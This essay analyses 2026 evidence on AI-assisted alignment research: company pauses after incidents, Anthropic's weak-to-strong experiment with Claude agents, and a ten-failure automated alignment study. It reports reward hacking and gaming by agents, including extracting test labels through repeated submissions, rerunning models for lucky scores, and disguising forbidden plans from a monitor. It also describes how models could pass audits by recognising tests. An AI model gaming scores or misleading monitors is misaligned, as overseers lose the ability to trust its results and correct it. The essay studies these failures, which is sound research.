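The pauses show that a company in a race will sometimes stop for safety, which refutes a crude form of the claim. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up training time and disclosed failures that embarrassed them. MIRI's own claim is harder to refute, because being careful enough with AI-assisted alignment research includes stopping before anything has gone wrong outside the laboratory.

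Most of the pauses came after incidents. OpenAI stopped training in July because its agents had already attacked another company, and Anthropic's pauses followed unauthorised access to real systems. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, Nolan (2026) reports that some experts thought OpenAI's own rules might already have required a halt. The September pause also followed an incident, an escape that OpenAI says it contained.

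Four precautionary decisions are the strongest evidence here against the conduct claim. OpenAI restricted Astra because of preliminary evidence about its capabilities, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests. In early April, nearly four months before disclosing its incidents, Anthropic moved many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy, and let this work take priority over research where necessary, according to Gizmodo. Around the same time, it said it would not release its Mythos model to the public because of cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI's decisions are weaker evidence than Anthropic's because they came within about ten weeks of the Hugging Face incident, and it is hard to know what the company would have done had the incident not happened.

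Even a company that intends to stop in advance can do so only if its tests reveal a problem. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as its models later showed, and says that the most worrying behaviour is still difficult to spot at that stage.

The significance of the pauses depends on what kind of failures one expects later. People who expect AI to improve gradually, with small disasters before large ones, can point to 2026 as an example of this process working, because the companies stopped and made repairs after failures that everyone survived. Yudkowsky's argument concerns a first failure that kills everyone, leaving no company able to respond. No event so far can settle this disagreement.

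OpenAI stopped for two weeks and then for 11 days, and Anthropic paused its riskier environments for several weeks. But if people needed a year to check an automated researcher's work, a company would have to wait that long while its rivals continued. Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy in February suggest that it would not expect to wait alone. It now supports coordinated and verifiable limits on the pace of frontier development, which is closer to MIRI's view that governments must make everyone stop than to Anthropic's earlier promise.

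Most of what is publicly known about these decisions comes from the companies themselves or from anonymous staff, though that may change. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the company's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The same week, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors are to get access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, and that METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

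Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements with evaluators but argues they fall short of that promise. Apollo, for example, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

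## The weak-to-strong experiment with nine Claude agents

In December 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team published a way to study how people might supervise an AI smarter than themselves. OpenAI disbanded the team five months later. Leike returned to the problem at Anthropic, and in April 2026 he and four colleagues reported that nine Claude agents working on it had scored far higher than two human researchers.

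### Weak-to-strong supervision

The problem is hard to study directly because that would require an AI whose work people can no longer judge. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a weak language model in place of the people and a stronger one in place of the AI. In this method, called weak-to-strong supervision, the weak model (the teacher) labels a set of examples, getting some wrong, and the researchers train the strong model (the student) on those labels.

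The student might learn to copy the teacher, including its mistakes. Burns and colleagues hoped it would do better, because a strong model has already learned a great deal before the teacher is involved. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. The teacher then only has to draw out what the student has already learned.

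They measured success as performance gap recovered (PGR). This compares the student with its teacher and with a ceiling, which is the score the strong model gets after training on correct labels:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right and the ceiling is 80%, so the gap is 20 points. A student that gets 64.6% right has recovered 4.6 of those points, a PGR of 0.23. One that gets 79.4% right has recovered 19.4, a PGR of 0.97. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

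Burns and colleagues tried this with models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language datasets, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was as good as GPT-2, a much older model, and nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training objective to encourage confident predictions. Results were much worse for predicting people's preferences, the task closest to how companies train chatbots, and no method worked consistently in all three settings. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a theoretical paper from 2025, traces the main limits to the quality of the teacher and the choice of training objective. It also warns that a student trained for too long on weak labels starts to learn the teacher's errors.

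Burns and colleagues describe two ways the real problem could be harder than the stand-in. A superhuman model will probably be good at predicting people, so it could easily learn to give the answers its supervisors would give, including their mistakes. Today's student models may not be as good at imitating a small model. Today's models have also read many examples of people doing these tasks well. There may be no such examples of superhuman work, so a model's superhuman knowledge could be harder to draw out.

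### The agents and the human baseline

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat (half a billion parameters) as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base (four billion) as the student. They chose this pair because the gap between the models was large, the teacher did better than chance, and each training run took less than two hours.

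The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Part of the test data came from the same sources as the training data and part came from different ones. To set a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers:

- training the student on all the teacher's labels
- training it only on the labels the teacher was confident about
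- drawing out the student's own judgement without any labels
- training the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge

Their best PGR was 0.23.

The nine agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own sandbox for running experiments, the code for the baseline methods, and access to a shared forum and a store for exchanging code. The researchers kept the correct labels out of the sandboxes. An agent could send predictions to a remote server any number of times, and the server returned a PGR each time. Each agent got a different, deliberately vague starting point. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one agent's instructions recommended interpretability tools and another's recommended reweighting the training data. The agents chose everything else.

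The nine Claude agents reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97 within five days. They worked a combined 800 hours, and computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

Wen and colleagues write that the agents outperform human researchers, but the humans tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would also have put in only 112 hours. With 800 hours and the same freedom, they might have done much better than 0.23. The cost is more impressive than the comparison, since the $22 an hour includes computing and is far less than an AI researcher earns.

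The starting points made a large difference. In a second run without them, nine agents soon converged on a few ideas such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They finished at almost three times the human baseline, or a PGR somewhat below 0.7. But in development runs, agents did worse when the researchers gave them more detailed guidance in the form of a fixed workflow, because it pushed them into full-scale training before they had checked an idea's basic assumption. Agents without a workflow tended to run a small experiment first.

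People did an important part of the research by choosing the problem, the models, the data and the score, and by making sure the agents did not all pursue the same idea. Most of this is what Cotton-Barratt calls conceptual research. The agents worked out how to reach the aim people had set and did nearly all the empirical work.

### What the agents found

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. The best of the five makes use of a simple fact: which reply is better does not depend on which one the model reads first. It has five steps:

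1. **Find the student's own opinion.** The program shows the strong model each pair of replies in both orders and records the activity inside it. It then searches each layer of the network for a direction that consistently separates better replies from worse ones. This technique needs no correct labels, but it cannot tell which end of the direction means "better". The program picks the end that agrees with most of the teacher's labels.
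2. **Decide which labels to trust.** If the teacher's label agrees with the student's internal opinion, the program gives the example a weight based on whichever of the two is more confident. If they disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the example gets very little weight.
3. **Train briefly.** The strong model goes once through a training set in which examples with high weights appear more often.
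4. **Refine without labels.** The program makes small random changes to some of the model's parameters and tries each change, and its opposite, on 200 unlabelled training examples. It moves the parameters towards versions that are confident and give the same verdict in either order.
5. **Combine many runs.** The program repeats all this from 16 random starting points, drops the most extreme predictions and averages the rest.

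Much of this was already known. Burns and others had published the technique in the first step years earlier, and averaging over many runs is standard practice. The agent's main contribution was getting the parts to work together.

The first difficulty that Burns and colleagues describe matters for this method because a superhuman model might have one internal direction for which answer is better and another for which answer its supervisors would call better. Both would stay consistent when the replies swap places, but the second would agree with the supervisors' labels more often, so the program could pick it instead of the first. A teacher with half a billion parameters probably does not cause this problem, because little in the student's training would have taught it how that particular model errs.

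The other methods mostly vary how much the student relies on each label. One (0.68) trains the student first on the half of the data that the teacher is most confident about, then on all of it at a lower learning rate. Another (0.62) measures how much the student's error on each example falls during training and softens the labels of examples where it falls little. A third (0.75), which the researchers call "alien", keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the way the student already groups them internally.

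Wen and colleagues could still follow all of this, and they report that checking the agents' solutions took far less time than inventing them would have. The methods also stopped growing more complex after a while, even as scores kept rising. This is some evidence against MIRI's claim about checking, although it comes from a task with known answers. Wen and colleagues still expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify, and they suggest also training agents to keep their work understandable.

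### How the agents cheated

The agents also raised their scores in ways that had nothing to do with weak-to-strong supervision. On the mathematics task, where the student had to judge whether an answer was correct, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student treat that answer as correct. On the coding task, where the student had to judge whether a program worked, one agent ran the programs against tests it had written.

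To prevent such shortcuts, the researchers had collected the programs from several language models, so that no one model's style would reveal the answer. An agent got around this by grouping the programs by the model that had probably written them and working out which groups contained more correct ones. Because of these shortcuts, Wen and colleagues let the agents compete only on the chat task, which was harder to exploit, and kept mathematics and coding for later tests.

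Two other tricks used the scoring server and could work on any of the tasks. In one, an agent trained many copies of a model from different random seeds, kept the copy with the best test score and used it to train the next generation. In the other, agents extracted the correct labels by changing the answer to a single test question and resubmitting. If the score rose, the new answer was right, and if it fell, the old one was. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about, but with unlimited submissions it would work on any number.

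None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was extremely tight, around ten over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully and cheated anyway. Anthropic says it detected the cheating and disqualified the entries, so it does not think the results are invalid.

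That is reasonable for the clear cases, but there is no sharp line between picking a lucky seed and ordinary tuning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring in effect turned their test set into a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods. A method chosen this way will usually look somewhat better than it is. Taking test data from a different source did not help much, because the shortcuts for mathematics and coding also worked on that data. The researchers conclude that people should test agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

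The cheating gives limited support to the checking claim. People caught these tricks on small tasks where every question had a known answer, but they had not foreseen any of them and may have missed others.

### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

Wen and colleagues moved two of the methods from the chat task to mathematics and coding. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not to add or remove any part of a method.

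| Method | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' best | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| The agents' second best | 0.75 | Worse than the weak teacher alone |

The score of 0.47 on coding was still double the best human-tuned result. The second method failed on coding because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code than for mathematics. These results suggest that the best method does not depend on quirks of the chat data. The teacher and student remained the same, so the results do not show whether the method works on a stronger model.

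Anthropic separately applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using its production training system and data about which replies people find helpful. The best version improved the held-out score by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The Decoder reported in the headline of *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* that the results had "vanished in production".

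Accounts differ on which method failed. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder repeats this. But Wen and colleagues' technical post calls it one of the top ideas and gives it a PGR of only 0.78 on the chat task. If the post is right, Anthropic never tried in production the method that scored 0.97.

The method it did try begins by prompting the untrained strong model to choose between two replies, using several wordings and both orders. It uses the strength of each preference to estimate how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example. It then calculates the probability that each label is correct, trains the student on these probabilities, and repeats the estimate with the student's improved predictions. The method depends on the strong model having clear preferences at the start, and on the production data they were too weak to correct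 many labels.

Wen and colleagues suspect that they questioned Claude in the wrong way. They had it answer with a single letter, A or B, and did not try letting it reason first or measuring the probability it assigned to each full reply. The failure may therefore be due more to this crude way of questioning the model than to the method.

The failure is weak evidence for the transfer claim, although at first sight it looks like a small example of what the claim predicts. Anthropic tried one idea and changed the model, the data and the training system at the same time, so nobody can tell whether the stronger model caused the failure. The cause was probably an ordinary technical problem. MIRI worries about models that hide things or behave differently because they have new options, and Claude did neither. Anthropic also discovered the failure through a normal test that did no harm, whereas MIRI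 expects a decisive failure.

The trial gives better support to one premise of MIRI's argument, that success on a weak system is a poor guide to success on a stronger one. The method worked well on the small models, and only a trial on the production model showed that it did not work there. Developers could not safely run such a trial on a dangerous system. A more informative experiment would test several of the agents' methods, including the best one, on increasingly strong models. If PGR fell slowly and predictably, developers could estimate how well a method would work on the next model, while a sudden collapse would support MIRI's argument.

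Methods found by agents do sometimes work in real use. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents wrote software to detect and divide up passages in recordings of Quran recitation. The best program came from a one-hour run without supervision. It did about ten times better on held-out data than the existing system, which had taken months of manual work, and has since replaced that system in a working application. However, those agents worked on the actual task rather than a small stand-in for it. Telling them about the held-out data was also enough to stop them from memorising answers.

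### Replications and similar experiments

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication, although Anthropic released the code and data. The nearest parallel is *Athanor* (2026), in which four agents trained the same Qwen3-4B-Base model to be a general assistant, without a teacher model. The agents took 104 hours and cost about $12,000 in all. The resulting assistant scored 48.2 on held-out tests, against 47.9 for the assistant released by the base model's developer.

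*Athanor* therefore confirms that a small team of agents can match skilled people when the goal is to improve a numerical score. It also found similar weaknesses. The agents recombined known methods and settled early on one approach, much as the Claude agents did when they were not assigned starting points. They often checked the format of their training data but rarely checked whether the data was correct.

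Other studies found smaller or less reliable gains. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, the model Wen and colleagues used, had 12 hours to improve the results on each of 20 scientific benchmarks. It improved them by 10.4% on average, mainly by tuning settings and changing the networks' design. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that agents could produce competitive solutions to long AI research tasks, but not consistently, and that real innovation was rare.

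Anthropic has suggested that agents may not need research taste, a sense of which ideas are worth trying. If experiments are cheap enough, agents could try many ideas and keep whatever works. This happened on the chat task, but only after people had spread the agents across different ideas. The approach also requires a score that quickly and reliably shows which ideas work.

Anthropic says that it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that the experiment does not show today's models to be general-purpose alignment scientists. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, called the results "very early and tentative signs" in his newsletter Import AI (2026) and said that many caveats apply.

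### From scored problems to unscored ones

Wen and colleagues had another reason for choosing this problem. Much alignment research is fuzzy, so agents have no score like PGR to measure their progress. But if agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked in general, people could use it to train better judges of fuzzy work. People would act as the weak teacher by giving imperfect opinions on, say, research plans, and the method would draw out a stronger model's better judgement of those plans. This would help to automate the research that has no score.

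PGR depends on correct labels, which researchers need to train the ceiling model and to mark the test. Burns and colleagues point out that such labels will not exist for tasks that superhuman models can do but people cannot evaluate. On those tasks, nobody could calculate whether a method had recovered 97% of the gap or 20%. People would have to trust the method because it had worked on tasks they could mark, and the transfer claim is an objection to that inference.

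Researchers can partly test this by hiding the correct labels for a difficult task until the agents have finished, then checking whether the chosen method worked. The result would be more convincing if the agents had never seen a score for that kind of task. The test would still not cover tasks for which nobody has the answers, and people could not easily tell whether those tasks differ in a way that matters.

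Independent researchers have begun to study agents on open-ended questions, as in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Anthropic's next large study, published in August 2026, again used measurable problems, but its agents had several benchmarks for each one instead of a single score.

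## AI agents and human researchers on ten alignment failures

Much practical alignment work consists of finding something a model does wrong and training it to stop. Some models lie under pressure, agree with mistaken users, or obey malicious instructions hidden in a document, and researchers have published benchmarks for many such failures. In 2026, two Anthropic projects had AI agents try to fix such failures. The larger project compared the agents with human researchers. It also tested whether a weaker model could align a stronger one, the step that AI-assisted alignment research depends on.

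### The A3 agent

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes the smaller project. A person gives the system one example of bad behaviour. An agent guesses what in the request caused the behaviour, writes new requests that should cause it too, and tests them on the model. It also writes harmless versions of these requests, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything that looks similar. A second agent trains the model on this material, mixed with ordinary training data, and keeps adjusting the mix and the training settings.

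The target was a failure rate below 5%, with a loss of no more than 1% on tests of general ability. Zhang and colleagues tried A3 on sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), political bias and one type of jailbreak, mostly using Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. On tests that A3 wrote itself, using kinds of request it had kept out of training, the sycophancy rate fell to 5.3%, just above the target. On a published sycophancy benchmark written by other people, it fell only from 68% to 42%.

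A3 also worked much less well on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. That model lost general ability so easily that the agent used 85% of the training data to preserve that ability, which left little for the repair.

### How the ten-failure study worked

A3 chose data and settings for one standard training method. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, reported on agents that could also devise the method. Wen and Kirchner had both worked on the weak-to-strong experiment. The new agents worked on one failure at a time, each in a small open model with two to seven billion parameters, and followed a fixed loop:

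1. **Review the literature.** Four agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 search the web and write a shared survey of known methods, with enough detail for others to reproduce each one.
2. **Propose a method.** Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work in parallel. Each reads the survey and the others' results, ranks a few ideas and picks one.
3. **Write the paper first.** The agent describes the method, and why it should work, in a short paper without results. The system then freezes the paper, so the agent cannot change its reasoning afterwards to fit the outcome.
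4. **Pass inspection.** A monitor, also running Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects any method that uses benchmark data, or training examples that the agent or a larger model wrote. Another monitor checks that the code does what the paper describes.
5. **Train the model.** Each method gets about 30 minutes on one GPU.
6. **Get a score.** A separate evaluator tests the trained model and returns only overall figures, so the agent never sees a test question. The result goes to a forum and a leaderboard that all five agents share.

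The agents then started again, for up to 48 hours or until their scores stopped rising. They proposed 1,601 methods in all.

The ban on examples from larger models makes the experiment more informative. Without it, Opus 4.8 could have written ideal answers and trained the small model to imitate them, which would show little about how to align a model more capable than any available teacher. Under the ban, 74% of the methods trained the small model on its own outputs, usually after filtering out the bad ones.

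### The score

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the closed fraction, which is the share of the gap between the untrained model's score (the baseline) and a perfect score that training closed:

closed fraction = (trained model's score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

A model whose score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, has closed half the gap. The formula resembles performance gap recovered, but its ceiling is a perfect score instead of what a strong model can achieve.

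The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of the closed fractions. For three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the product of the three fractions. Fractions of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 give about 0.39, close to their ordinary average of 0.4. If the third fraction is 0 instead, the ordinary average is 0.3, but the geometric mean is 0. An agent therefore could not make up for zero progress on one benchmark with a high score on another.

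For each failure, Chen and colleagues hid one further benchmark from the agents. They also ran audits with Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool in which one model probes another for misaligned behaviour over several turns.

### What the agents achieved

The agents raised the score for every failure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the first version of the paper, give these figures for the winning methods:

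| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed | Size of the larger model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | 96% | 2 times |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when pressured | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 1.8 times |
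| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | 57% | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | 2 times |
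| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2 times |

For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. For each failure, Chen and colleagues then chose the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark. The gain remained in every case when they applied the same training procedure to a larger model.

The best method against deception illustrates the agents' work. The small model knew that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but it would give a different answer if a user offered a tip for a pleasing one or if a document in the prompt named Sydney as the capital. Training it to ignore all such additions would also teach it to ignore legitimate instructions. The agent therefore built pairs of examples that differed only in whether an added statement was true. The model learned to correct the false statements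 and accept the true ones, so it had to respond to whether a statement was true, not just to its presence.

The agents did much better when they could choose the training method, at least on sycophancy, where they closed 26% of the gap. When Chen and colleagues restricted them to ordinary supervised training, in which a model imitates example answers, the agents closed at most 6%, whatever data they used.

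Some of these gains were smaller in the Petri audits. Petri's judge, another Claude model, rates the worst behaviour in a conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. For prompt injection, the winning method lowered the average from 8.7 to 2.1. For deception, the winning method lowered it only from 7.5 to 5.7, about a quarter of the way to a perfect 1, although it had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did about as well in the audit. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so they do not claim that the gains level off. Even so, the model was not honest in longer conversations with an adversary, despite its high benchmark score for honesty.

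### The comparison with people

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers to provide a human baseline. Each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method under the same rules, and they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and used it to train the model with three random seeds.

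The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. On jailbreaks, the agents' method closed 67% of the gap, compared with 10% for the human idea. On deception, the figures were 82% and 68%, and both methods centered on training the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the humans. On reward hacking they did so at once, because every human idea had scored zero. On the four failures where a human idea scored above zero and passed the check on general ability, they took 8.6 hours on average.

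The main weakness of the comparison is that the human researchers submitted proposals without ever seeing a score, while the agents could try something, see which benchmark had not improved, and fix that. The geometric mean increased this disadvantage, because a good idea could score zero due to one flaw that a quick test would have revealed. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so part of it is luck. Chen and colleagues point out both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They read it as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

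Anthropic is less careful in its summary, where it says that agents closed 85% of the deception gap and people closed 20%. The agents' figure is an average of the best methods from several runs, while the human figure is an average of all the human ideas. A fairer test would give people the same number of scored attempts, or judge the agents by their first proposals. The difference in cost would probably remain. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, not counting GPUs, while Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour.

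They also tested whether people could help by setting the direction. In 30 runs, the agents had to start from a human idea, though they could abandon it after a fair try, and in 30 others they chose their own. Both groups reached similar scores. Giving each of the five agents a different human idea did not help with jailbreaks either. The agents explored more widely at first, but this advantage disappeared after about 20 methods.

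The agents still drew on human ideas. Every agent had access to the survey of published research, and most improved on methods from it. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of the proposals built on one published technique. When the researchers removed the survey from a sycophancy run without internet access, the best score fell from 29% to 21%, although they ran each condition only once. One more expert's suggestion probably adds little to the published research on a well-studied failure, but it might add more for a failure with no literature.

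### What the repairs cost

Safety training can make a model less useful, so Chen and colleagues tested three general abilities: college-level knowledge, school mathematics and following precise instructions. They disqualified a method if, on any of the three tests, the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 or 300 questions per test, these intervals are wide, and the check could miss a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points.

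Instruction-following scores fell under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of the failures. The winning method for reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. Each drop alone could be due to chance, but a fall in instruction following under all ten methods is hard to explain by chance, even though some of the comparisons share an untrained model. Anthropic's statement that the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities" is therefore too strong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the capability check rules out a collapse but does not show that ability stayed the same.

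A similar problem appeared when the researchers gave agents a week to work on larger models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, and had Petri score ten kinds of bad behaviour together. Both models became safer on all ten, but the highest-scoring version of the smaller model also refused harmless requests more often. The researchers had expected this shortcut and checked for it, rejecting that version and 68 others. The best version that passed scored less than half as much, so without the check the agents would have seemed far more successful, partly because they had made the model less helpful.

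### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In most of these experiments, a strong model repaired much weaker ones. Leike's plan needs weaker models to repair stronger ones, which Chen and colleagues tried once. They had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 (a version saved partway through training). On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, they put Sonnet 5 at 156 and Opus 4.8 at 158.

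Sonnet 5 had to deal with ten failures at once, and a Petri audit scored each attempt. To keep the experiment fast and cheap, the researchers let Sonnet 5 create training data but not new training methods. They rejected any attempt that made one failure significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it show more signs of recognising a test.

In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions. The best one closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint's Petri score and a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5's best solution used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets, while preference training for Tülu 3, an open model, used about 300,000 pairs of answers. Anthropic describes the solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own production procedure.

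This is the study's most favourable result for the plan that MIRI rejects. By this measure, a weaker model achieved nine-tenths of what Anthropic's full alignment training achieved, in less than three days. The result also bears on the danger claim, because Anthropic had a model trustworthy enough to do this job under supervision even though it has not solved alignment for superintelligence.

The test was still much easier than the real problem. The checkpoint had already received some supervised training with alignment-relevant data, so Sonnet 5 did not start from an unaligned model. Sonnet 5's 2,400 examples may have strengthened behaviour that Anthropic had begun to teach, which would also help explain why so few were enough. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the test on a checkpoint without that training, so we don't know how much the result depended on it.

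The comparison of 65% with 72% also favours Sonnet 5. On the small models, the agents optimised something else and Petri was an independent test. Here the Petri score was itself the target, and the 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts to raise it. Chen and colleagues give no result for the new model on a separate test. A new audit that neither version had trained for would be fairer. The production training also had to prepare the model for much more than these ten failures, so the efficiency comparison is weak evidence of what a full replacement would need.

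The paper is also unclear about which ten failures the audit covered. Its main text describes them as the same ten as in the small-model experiments. The appendix it refers to has a different list, which includes sexual content, self-harm and emotional reliance but not power seeking, reward hacking or prompt injection. If Chen and colleagues used the appendix's list, the audit left out some of the failures that matter most to MIRI's argument.

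Finally, the experiment covered a single step of two points, between models from the same company. The overseer was only slightly weaker than the model it trained, and both people and present models can recognise the failures involved. Leike's plan would require many such steps, and after some of them people could no longer tell whether the last step had worked. A more demanding test would have the newly trained model align the next one, and so on through several generations. Independent auditors could then check whether small errors accumulate.

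### Cheating

The rules forbade cheating, and after each run a monitor searched the agents' work, including their written reasoning, for attempts to cheat. It found them in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score from noise. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents made training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewing monitor. Some attempts fell into more than one category.

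Only one of these methods reached the top three on a leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None became a winning method. This is partly because of the design, since agents that submit a whole model and never see individual test answers have less to exploit than the agents in the weak-to-strong experiment.

The 2.4% figure includes only what the monitor caught. Anthropic says it is cautiously optimistic that it found most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention such attempts in its reasoning, but it warns that this might not be true of future models. The eight attempts to mislead the reviewer were crude and unsuccessful, but they matter more for the checking claim than the 26 reruns, because in each one an agent tried to make its work look acceptable to the monitor that had to approve it.

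### How the claims changed between versions

Chen and colleagues made the paper more cautious when they revised it. The first title said automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. The new title drops that word and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, a limit already in the original abstract. The revised abstract says the agents "largely" preserved general ability and calls the human methods "one-shot". The main results are the same in both versions.

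Chen and colleagues also changed their description of what decides whether a fix works. In the first version, they wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides this. They now write that benchmarks or evaluations fixed in advance do, "rather than open-ended human judgment". The new wording is more accurate, since language models grade many of the answers and fallible people choose the benchmarks before the agents start.

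### Larger models and failures nobody has measured

The tests on larger models are evidence against a broad form of the transfer claim. All ten methods still worked on a model the agents had not used, which in some cases came from a different developer. By contrast, Anthropic could not get the weak-to-strong method to work on a production model.

However, the larger models had at most 14 billion parameters, were no more able than the small ones to escape control or take power, and showed the same kinds of failure. These tests could not produce the new kinds of failure that MIRI expects in dangerous systems. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements last after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could undo a repair that had passed every test.

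In the Petri experiments with larger models, the researchers rejected attempts that made the model more aware of being tested, but they measured this awareness only from the model's output. A model that behaved well because it recognised the test would have passed if its output didn't mention the test.

Chen and colleagues describe three ways in which using AI to align AI could fail. One is that an agent could cheat and try harder than theirs did to avoid detection. Another is slow feedback. Their agents could try many ideas because each took half an hour, but some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. Alignment could then improve more slowly than general ability, where feedback is easier to get.

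Some failures have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models to measure. An agent that works by raising a score can do nothing about them. In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues cite as an example the unauthorised access by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed in July. Anthropic's researchers had already concluded from the weak-to-strong experiment that the main bottleneck was shifting to designing evaluations, and away from coming up with ideas and testing them.

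The study gives some reason to doubt that repairing known failures would also prevent unknown ones, because some repairs didn't even work on other versions of the same failure. When a team of agents worked with only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed only 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third. Three more teams each worked with a single jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods brought almost no average improvement on benchmarks the teams had not seen. The agents' methods carried over well only when the agents had used several different benchmarks to guide their search.

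The study deliberately avoids the hardest cases. Bowkis and colleagues argue that research on hard-to-supervise tasks will contain systematic errors that nobody detects, and partly for that reason, Chen and colleagues chose failures that already have benchmarks. To deal with unmeasured failures, they suggest training a model to forecast, from the history of earlier generations, which failures the next one will show. This might work for faults that grow gradually, such as sycophancy, but it would help least with a failure that had no precursor in weaker systems, which is the kind MIRI expects to be fatal.

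## How much AI contributes to research that has no ready-made score

The agents in Anthropic's two studies always had a score to raise, which soon showed whether an idea had worked. Many research questions have no such score, so researchers have to decide what would count as an answer, notice when an approach has failed and judge whether a result is worth reporting. Outside researchers have tested agents on whole questions of this kind, and the AI companies have published figures on how much AI does for their own staff.

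### Research questions from two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, then had the papers' own authors grade the results. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agents could not look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

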